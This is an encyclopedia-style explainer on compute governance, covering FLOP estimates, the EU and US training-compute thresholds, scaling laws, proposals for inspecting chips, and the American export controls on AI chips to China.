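# Compute governance in AI safety and the later doubts about training-compute thresholds

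## Training compute, chips and thresholds explained

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or information about it, to pursue policy goals for artificial intelligence (AI). In this field, computing power is called "compute", which can mean the chips themselves or the number of operations a task uses. Between about 2018 and 2023, researchers worried about severe risks from AI came to see compute as the most practical thing to govern. The most capable systems need thousands of specialised chips, and a government can find, count and withhold chips far more easily than data or ideas. In the early 2020s, governments acted on compute in two main ways. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several laws and orders set requirements for models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at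 10^25 operations (a one with 25 zeros), and American measures have used 10^26.

From 2024, fixed training-compute thresholds began to look less reliable. Developers kept finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, some new models gained much of their strength by reasoning at length while answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models at low cost. Governments may still be able to control chips, even if a count of training operations is a poor way to identify dangerous models.

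### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Total FLOP measure the amount of computation in a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed. The abbreviations look similar, and readers new to the subject often confuse them.

A language model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, uses "post-training" for all training outside pre-training. During post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and improves at particular skills such as coding.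 Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an answer, one token at a time, while the parameters stay fixed.

A short formula gives the training compute of most language models:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, a forward pass uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes roughly twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to about 6N per token.

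GPT-3 is a good example because OpenAI published both inputs. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports 3.14 × 10^23 from the same calculation with a slightly more exact parameter count.

The formula leaves out the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The resulting error can be small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, about 6 per cent below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

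The word "active" matters much more, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total but 13 billion active for any token. Training on 17 trillion tokens therefore comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model well over the threshold.

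Post-training needs its own arithmetic. In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. The writing itself costs compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts 8N for each token the model writes, or 10N where a reference copy of the model must also process the answer. Post-training used to be a small item all the same. Erben and colleagues guess that one part of it, fine-tuning on example answers, added about 1 per cent to the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. (Their estimate for that part is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the whole training of GPT-3.)

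For a model with N parameters, inference takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes, because it needs only the forward pass. A model must therefore process three times as many tokens in use as in training before its inference compute matches its training compute. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens. A popular service can process that many, but training-compute totals exclude the compute this uses.

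Which compute counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training text and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count. In distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, the compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count either. Erben and colleagues recommended also leaving out the compute used to generate artificial text, arguing that developers can reuse the text like any other dataset, but they conceded that the AI Act's recitals support counting it.

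### From FLOP to chips and days

A threshold like 10^25 FLOP is easier to understand as a number of chips. The usual reference is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia lists its speed at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate by exploiting zeros in the network. Without sparsity, the peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15.

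No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs in its methods page, *Estimation*. Meta measured 38 to 43 per cent on Llama 3, or 380 to 430 trillion useful FLOP/s from each H100, so about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100 is a fair working figure.

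Dividing a training run's total compute by the cluster's useful throughput gives the time it takes. Ten thousand H100s deliver 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Thirty thousand H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days.

| Training run or legal line | Total FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 22 hours | 7 hours |
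| European Union line | 10^25 | 29 days | 10 days |
| Llama 3.1, largest model (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 110 days | 37 days |
| Line in American measures | 10^26 | 289 days | 96 days |

Developers rarely want to wait 289 days. Leading training runs usually take two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a developer aiming for 10^26 needs tens of thousands of H100s in one place, or fewer of a faster chip. Few companies owned a cluster that powerful in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s at its Memphis site by July 2024, enough to reach 10^26 in about a month. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, training compute takes about nineteen months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two legal thresholds.

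These conversions hold only for one chip at one level of utilisation. Nvidia's newer B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice that of the H100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady utilisation of 21 per cent for a pre-training run on the B300, or about 4.7 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, which is only slightly more than Meta achieved on the H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, a B300 would deliver nearly twice as much. Training time also depends on number format. The H100 runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, and both Epoch AI and the Commission count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit can reach the same legal total in as little as half the time.

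An outsider can reverse the same calculation to estimate a model's training compute: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. This doesn't require knowing the model's design, which developers often keep secret. Across 23 models for which both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts either method and asks for accuracy within 30 per cent. Errors of that size are tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but they leave room for dispute about whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

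### What scaling laws predict

Findings known as scaling laws give reason to expect that the number of operations used in training tracks a model's ability. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of widely varying sizes and measured each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text it had not seen. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. This gain is modest but dependable, and developers plan by it. Meta fitted its curves on trial runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated nearly four thousandfold to choose a size for its largest Llama 3 model. The extrapolation gave a recommended size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built the model with 405 billion.

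Compute only produces this improvement if the developer divides it well between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on at least 4.3 trillion tokens, about fourteen times the number used for GPT-3. Two models trained with the same total FLOP can therefore differ in quality because one developer divided the compute better.

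Loss measures how well a model predicts the next word, but regulators worry about whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. The relationship between loss and a particular ability is much less regular than the one between compute and loss. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts loss well, average scores over many tasks weakly, and performance on any single task unreliably. Researchers have improved some predictions of ability. Meta forecast its largest model's score on one science-question benchmark before training, and the forecast was only slightly low. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits curves directly to the rate at which models solve test problems. But forecasts like Meta's concern one developer scaling up one training recipe. Epoch AI notes that the link between compute and benchmark scores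 weakens, though it does not disappear, when models differ in design, data or training method. A legal threshold has to compare models from different companies and years, where the link is weakest.

### Chip controls and compute thresholds

Compute governance is a broad category that includes both chip controls and compute thresholds, which have little else in common. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) group its uses by whether they help a government see who is building what, influence who gets to build, or enforce rules. The measures they discuss vary widely, and include reports from cloud companies about large training runs, cheap computing time for under-resourced researchers, and physical limits on how many chips can work together.

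Chip controls restrict who may buy advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. They apply before any model exists and limit everything a buyer might do with the hardware, including inference. They fail when the wrong people get chips. A compute threshold places duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, but doesn't stop them from training those models. Under the AI Act, these duties include notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. A threshold fails when training compute is a poor guide to which models should carry these duties, or when nobody finds out how much compute a model used.

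Suppose a company with lawful access to chips finds a more efficient training method and spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a model as dangerous as one that took 3 × 10^25 two years earlier. The new model falls at half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator relying on the threshold alone would miss it. Chip controls could still keep rivals behind. A rival who cannot buy advanced chips may copy the method, but the firms with the most chips will use it to build something stronger. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, makes this argument about efficiency gains in general: they spread any given ability more widely, but the most capable models stay with the few who have the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving models.

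The argument has a limit, which Heim and colleagues illustrate with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It outperformed humans at this task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, which a hundred H100s could perform in a month. If a specialised model trained with that little compute were dangerous, it would fall below any threshold now in law. Chip controls would do little to stop it either, since a hundred chips are easy to get.

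For the opposite case, suppose smugglers use front companies to deliver 30,000 H100s to a developer that export rules bar from buying them. Three months later the developer has a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the chip controls have failed completely. If it then offers the model in Europe, the threshold still works as intended, because the training run used ten times the threshold amount of compute and the duties apply however the developer got the chips. The developer might lie about the total, but anyone who learns roughly how many chips it ran, and for how long, can estimate it. If the developer keeps the model at home, European law does not apply.

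## How AI safety researchers came to favour compute, 2018 to 2023

Researchers proposed governing AI through its hardware several years before any government set a compute threshold. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, made an early argument for this approach. He argued that hardware shapes who controls AI, whereas most writing on AI's social effects mentioned faster chips only as a cause of recent progress. He thought governments could monitor and steer hardware more easily than software or data, because its production is more centralised.

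Hwang's evidence that compute mattered came largely from computer vision. In 2010 and 2011, no team in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into categories, got its error rate below 25 per cent. A neural network called AlexNet did so in 2012, after training on two graphics cards for less than a week. Hwang was concerned about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states, and the tools he had in mind included export controls, support for domestic chipmakers and hardware standards. He also warned that control over compute might not stay effective, because new methods could reduce the need for compute, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have a reason to develop such methods.

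Two months later, OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez better known as *AI and Compute*. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Where a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations. Otherwise they estimated the total from the chips and the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the two methods gave results within 10 per cent of each other, at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A 300,000-fold rise from there gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 three years later.

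Amodei and Hernandez observed that new algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". That became a standard argument for governing compute, but they didn't propose to regulate it. Their post closed by urging early work on safety and misuse, and a later OpenAI addendum suggested more public funding for academic research. The post also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which is the design behind today's language models. Training it took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

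Some readers took the trend as a sign that very powerful AI was close. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might plausibly arrive soon. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, who both worked in the field, replied sceptically. A forum post about the debate, *On AI and Compute*, describes them as research fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity's survival.

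Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long experiments could keep growing so fast. OpenAI put the hardware cost of the largest runs at several million dollars and the world's annual spending on hardware of all kinds at about a trillion. Spending that starts at $5 million and grows tenfold a year would reach a trillion dollars in just over five years, unless chips get cheaper. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion about timing. One reason is that progress which took 300,000 times more compute should slow when spending can't keep up.

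Training compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend. If it had grown tenfold a year, the largest training run would have passed 10^30 FLOP by early 2025, when Grok-3 actually passed 10^26. Epoch AI's rate of 4.4-fold a year is equivalent to a doubling every five to six months. But this argument was about forecasts, and it left open whether governments could use chips to govern AI.

### From checking claims to restricting access

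In early 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, which expressed the link between compute and performance as a formula. That April, Brundage and colleagues (2020) published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which included hardware proposals that had grown out of a workshop a year earlier. They wanted AI developers to be able to prove claims about their own conduct to outsiders. To that end, they proposed security features for AI chips, such as a guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. They also wanted governments to give academics more computing power, so that people with no financial stake could check companies' claims.

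Of the proposals by Brundage and colleagues, precise compute accounting most resembled the reporting rules in later laws. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company owns can compare it with the amount the company reports for a project, and a large gap may point to undeclared work. They asked only that one or more labs try this on a single project, and declined to call for comprehensive reporting by everyone. Totals from different companies were hard to compare because there was no standard for counting operations, and an 8-bit operation demands less of a chip than a 64-bit one. They also pointed to cloud companies, which serve many AI developers and already check who their customers are. In a footnote, they noted that experts disagreed about how much progress in AI depends on large amounts of compute.

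*Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) presented compute governance as a field of its own. Lennart Heim, who had trained as an electrical engineer, wrote the series in about 300 hours for a Stanford programme on existential risks. He gave three reasons why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data: it fills large buildings, uses a great deal of energy and water, and comes from a highly concentrated supply chain. He took these reasons from a list of research ideas that Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier had published the same year.

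Heim's goal differed from that of Brundage and colleagues, who wanted to help willing companies prove good behaviour. From his reading and conversations, Heim reported that people in AI governance had no clear agreement on what to pursue in general, but were closer to agreeing on restricting compute for "less cautious actors". He expected much harsher export rules on AI hardware within the next decades, and the United States imposed sweeping ones a year later, in October 2022. He also complained that developers rarely published how much compute went into their models, even though compute's main attraction was that people could count it.

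Doubts about the trend continued alongside this work. *AI and Compute* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), agreed that many record-setting models owed more to larger networks and stronger computers than to new concepts, but asked how much longer computing power could drive progress.

### Shavit's design for inspecting training runs

If governments agreed to forbid certain training runs, an inspector visiting a data centre couldn't tell a forbidden run from a permitted one by looking, because both use the same chips and may differ only in code and data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out how an inspector might tell them apart. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind released in 2022.) He modelled the scheme on nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy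 Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their uranium for power and not for bombs. He assumed that a developer might cheat whenever it expected to go undetected, and might have help from a government's hackers.

The scheme has five steps:

1. **Governments register the chips.** In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors count the chips that leave each factory and follow them to the buyer, and a shared register records who owns each one. Owners must report resales and losses.
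2. **Each chip logs traces of its work.** A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the parameters. At random moments the chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly freezes it, copies the slice to the owner's storage and computes a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that, in practice, only the original data will match. The chip can keep the hash where only the firmware can write. Because the timing is random, the owner can't swap in false parameters just before a snapshot.
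3. **The developer keeps a transcript of every training run.** It contains the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. The developer gives the inspectors only hashes of it, so the contents stay secret. Small runs need transcripts too, since a single slice doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from.
4. **Inspectors examine a random sample of chips.** They check the serial number against the register, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. A skilled owner can defeat a chip's security features, but usually only by damaging the chip in ways an inspector would notice.
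5. **The two sides match hashes to transcripts.** They use a set of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. There they rerun a few short stretches of the training and check that the results come close to the recorded ones. A program then tests the transcript against the agreed rule without showing the inspectors the data.

The rule in the last step could limit total compute, or it could concern the training data, the share of reinforcement learning or the finished model's test scores. Shavit suggested combining these. He noted that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict a model's capabilities, which made it hard to choose a principled limit.

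Sampling is what makes the scheme affordable, because one incriminating chip is enough to expose a run. Let q be the share of an owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, and w the chance that such a chip logged at least one snapshot. Each random inspection finds evidence with probability qw, so s inspections all miss with probability (1 − qw)^s. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

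s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − qw)

A 30-day training run of about 10^25 FLOP would need some 3,800 H100s at peak speed, or 3.8 per cent of the chips of an owner with 100,000. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one during the run. A 90 per cent chance of detecting the run would then require a little over 60 chip inspections a month, or 771 a year by Shavit's calculation. Real training runs reach well under half of a chip's peak speed, so a cheat would need more chips and would be easier to catch.

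Smaller training runs require more inspections, in almost inverse proportion to their size. Across ten million chips, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks a year to catch runs of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 77,000 for runs of 10^25 and 2.4 million for runs the size of GPT-3. Shavit also estimated staffing for ten million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100. Catching 10^25-FLOP runs anywhere would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

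By the same arithmetic, if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, catching everyone who trains for it would take about ten times as many inspections. Shavit recognised this, but suggested that the most worrying models might still be those at the frontier, which would stay large. In an appendix, Shavit acknowledged "intense disagreement" in the field about how long advanced models would need large-scale training.

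Shavit offered the design as a set of problems to solve. The hardest is proving that a transcript is genuine. Researchers had already built forgeries that fooled existing methods. A cheating developer also knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training run cost. Committing to the training data in advance makes forgery harder, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning.

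AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI jobs, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Once a forbidden model existed, people could copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Two years later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed open questions about how to build such mechanisms.

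### Compute enters the policy proposals of 2023

Shavit's paper appeared in March 2023, and proposals aimed directly at governments followed within months. The best-known short list was *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), published in April. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on AI risk, and sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic. Seven of his twelve ideas depend on compute in some way. Three concern hardware directly: security features on advanced chips, tracking of chips with licences for large clusters, and means to shut clusters down quickly. Four more would apply export controls, licensing, information security and testing requirements to "frontier AI models". He said the simplest way to define these models was by training compute, for example as much as $1 billion could buy at the time.

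Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. He left chip export controls off the list because he saw both pros and cons in them. He thought they could still help his other ideas, since controls on chipmaking machines would help keep the supply chain intact so that later rules could rely on it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, answered a White House request for advice in 2023. Its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* recommended that frontier developers report training runs above a certain threshold and that cloud companies identify their largest customers. It also asked for a bigger budget to enforce the October 2022 chip controls.

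*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) had 24 authors, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier models by what they might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator can't test for such abilities before a model exists, and Anderljung and colleagues thought even a finished model could have undetected dangerous abilities. So they suggested using a very large amount of training compute as "an initial way" to identify candidates. A footnote put the figure at 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had yet used. President Biden's executive order adopted the same number three months later.

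Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about the compute threshold. They said their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and that the scope should depend on more than compute because better data and algorithms can also produce leading models. Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes the limits of AI's abilities. In practice, that could mean models trained with more compute than any already in use, so the threshold would rise as the field advanced. The paper also lists ways to make a model more capable after release, such as asking it to reason step by step or giving it tools. It adds that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, regulators might do better to govern how people use them and to defend against dangerous uses.

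### Why compute became the favoured lever

Researchers themselves said they favoured compute because they lacked other measurable policy levers, so this explanation has the most direct support. Muehlhauser had written in 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome of advanced AI, and Heim found the same uncertainty in every area except compute. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, note that anyone can copy algorithms and data, but only one person at a time can use a chip. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, call compute governance particularly important "because it is feasible". Feasibility is a good reason to target chips rather than ideas, but it doesn't make training compute a good measure of danger.

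Findings on scaling explain why people thought compute was worth governing. Shavit cites scaling research to justify using total compute as a sign of ability, and Anderljung and colleagues cite it as evidence that overall performance improves smoothly with scale. But the findings did not lead directly to regulation. OpenAI's 2018 analysis ended with a call for early work on safety and misuse and proposed no rules on compute, and Hwang had argued for governing hardware before that analysis appeared.

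The concentration of the chip industry comes up in nearly all of these texts, from Hwang's centralised production to Shavit's two dozen factories. A register of chips would be unworkable without it. But Hwang had already described that concentration in 2018, so it can't explain why detailed proposals multiplied five years later.

Politics explains the timing better. The October 2022 controls showed that the United States would restrict chips to limit what others could do with AI, and the proposals of 2023 built on them. Muehlhauser suggested using the controls' technical limits to decide which chips to track, while Shavit argued that reliable inspections might let the United States ease the controls on China. ChatGPT also came out the following month, and Muehlhauser said he was publishing his list because many people had asked him for policy ideas after recent advances in AI. This wider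 alarm may well have had a larger effect than the controls, but the texts don't separate the two.

By then the field also had people whose job was to develop the idea. Heim went from a student research project, with a mentor from CSET, to leading compute governance at GovAI, according to his Lawfare author profile, *Lennart Heim*. Muehlhauser ended his post by inviting readers with skills, contacts or money to help develop the proposals. Neither he nor Heim gave grant figures, so funding's role is harder to judge.

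These texts also came from a small, overlapping group. Shavit thanked Heim and Miles Brundage for comments, then co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with Brundage and others, and that paper thanks Heim, Muehlhauser and Hwang. Brundage, Heim and Anderljung all worked on the 2024 synthesis by Sastry and colleagues. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people working separately. Several authors also worked for companies that the rules would cover, and Anderljung and colleagues listed the danger that regulation informed by industry experts would favour industry.

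## Why chips can be controlled, and how the controls have worked

Before 2024, researchers who favoured governing compute had mostly given their reasons piecemeal. Sastry and colleagues combined those reasons into a single argument based on four properties of AI chips: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips for AI work, not the chips in phones and home computers.

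### Four properties of AI chips

Outsiders can detect the training of a leading model because it takes thousands of chips in one cluster. The building that houses them can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Data and algorithms leave no such trace because both fit on a disk.

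A good is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever has one can unplug it or refuse to rent it out. People who publish a dataset or algorithm have no such control over it. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Chips are easy to quantify because officials can count them and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues distinguish measuring hardware from measuring the compute that went into a model, which corresponds to the difference between chip controls and compute thresholds.

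A few companies dominate the hardest steps in the chip supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips. New suppliers can't appear quickly, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

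Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other ingredients of AI and against finished models:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

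The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They only compare the ingredients with one another, so compute could rank highest on every row and still be hard to control.

### What governments could do, and at what risk

The paper describes three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. One measure would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities and report very large jobs. Most AI development runs on rented chips, and cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing. They can also learn something about a job without reading its contents, because a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site.

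Allocation means influencing who gets compute and when. The boldest measure in the paper is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price. They would then resell the chips or rent them out, quickly or slowly depending on how fast they want AI to advance, similar to how central banks manage the money supply.

To enforce controls, chipmakers could limit the networking between chips. Chips exchange results constantly during a large training run. A chip with fast links to only a limited number of others would still handle smaller jobs, but nobody could combine enough of them to train a frontier model.

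Sastry and colleagues think it would be inadequate to regulate AI through its uses, which is how most industries are regulated. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states could run stolen ones. Some dangers could also arise inside the developer's company before any release.

The paper acknowledges that monitoring chips could expose private data and trade secrets, and that a regulator that knew about every large training run would be an exceptional target for spies. Limiting chip production would raise prices, which would most hurt people who already struggle to afford compute. Control over chips could also concentrate power. The paper also warns that controls could become less effective as algorithms and hardware improve, miss dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and give those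 subject to them a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. Its proposed safeguards include exempting small-scale computing and regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover. Its authors disagreed about which of the measures, if any, would be desirable.

### Can a developer hide a large training run?

A data centre campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, provides a good test of detectability. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so they excluded one of the three zones, where the buildings had little cooling. In the other two they found four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling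 tower and blurred colours around moving fans indicated which buildings were running.

Cottier and Bye couldn't identify the chips from the images, so they inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Outsiders can therefore find a large AI data centre and roughly measure it, at least when its owner isn't hiding it, but they can't see what the chips are computing.

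A developer might avoid using one conspicuous building by spreading a training run over several sites. Dean Ball raised this possibility in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Proposed American rules would have made data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model. Ball pointed out that evaders could see from such a rule exactly how to get around it, by splitting the job between three or four facilities and staying below the limit at each.

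The technique is difficult because chips in different places have to synchronise billions of changing parameters, and the speed of light in optical fibre limits how quickly they can do so. Ball didn't know whether it would work across data centres with different owners or different chips, but he expected progress because almost everyone in the field would benefit. Large companies want to pool sites when no single place has enough electricity, universities want to combine small clusters, and Chinese developers have to make the most of scarce chips.

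A training run that crosses a legal threshold is much easier to hide by splitting it across sites than one that rivals the largest. Thirty thousand H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months, so four sites would need 7,500 each. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of compute, according to the figures on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page. At that rate, each site would draw about 16 megawatts, a small fraction of what the biggest data centres use. But the largest AI data centre in 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, and matching it would take some 150 of these smaller sites.

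Early public examples of such training were small. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet on several continents in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a much larger project, a network switched on in December 2025 that links computing sites in 40 Chinese cities and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence that anyone can train a frontier model across cities, because Introl is a vendor, the efficiency figure comes from the project itself, and sharing work between cities is easier than training one frontier model across them.

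Spreading a training run across facilities gets around rules that apply to each facility separately. A register that tracks chips from the factory to their owners, as Shavit proposed, would still show who had 30,000 of them, provided the register was accurate.

### The American chip controls

The United States has tested excludability on a large scale. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips, such as Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of the time. BIS also restricted chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Because the rules extended to chips made abroad with American technology, they also bound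 TSMC in Taiwan.

Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800, which kept almost all of the originals' computing speed but had slower links. This put them under one of the two limits, so Nvidia could legally sell them in China. DeepSeek later trained on H800s. In October 2023, BIS closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips on total performance and performance for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but fast memory. It is therefore poor for training but good for running finished models. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor.

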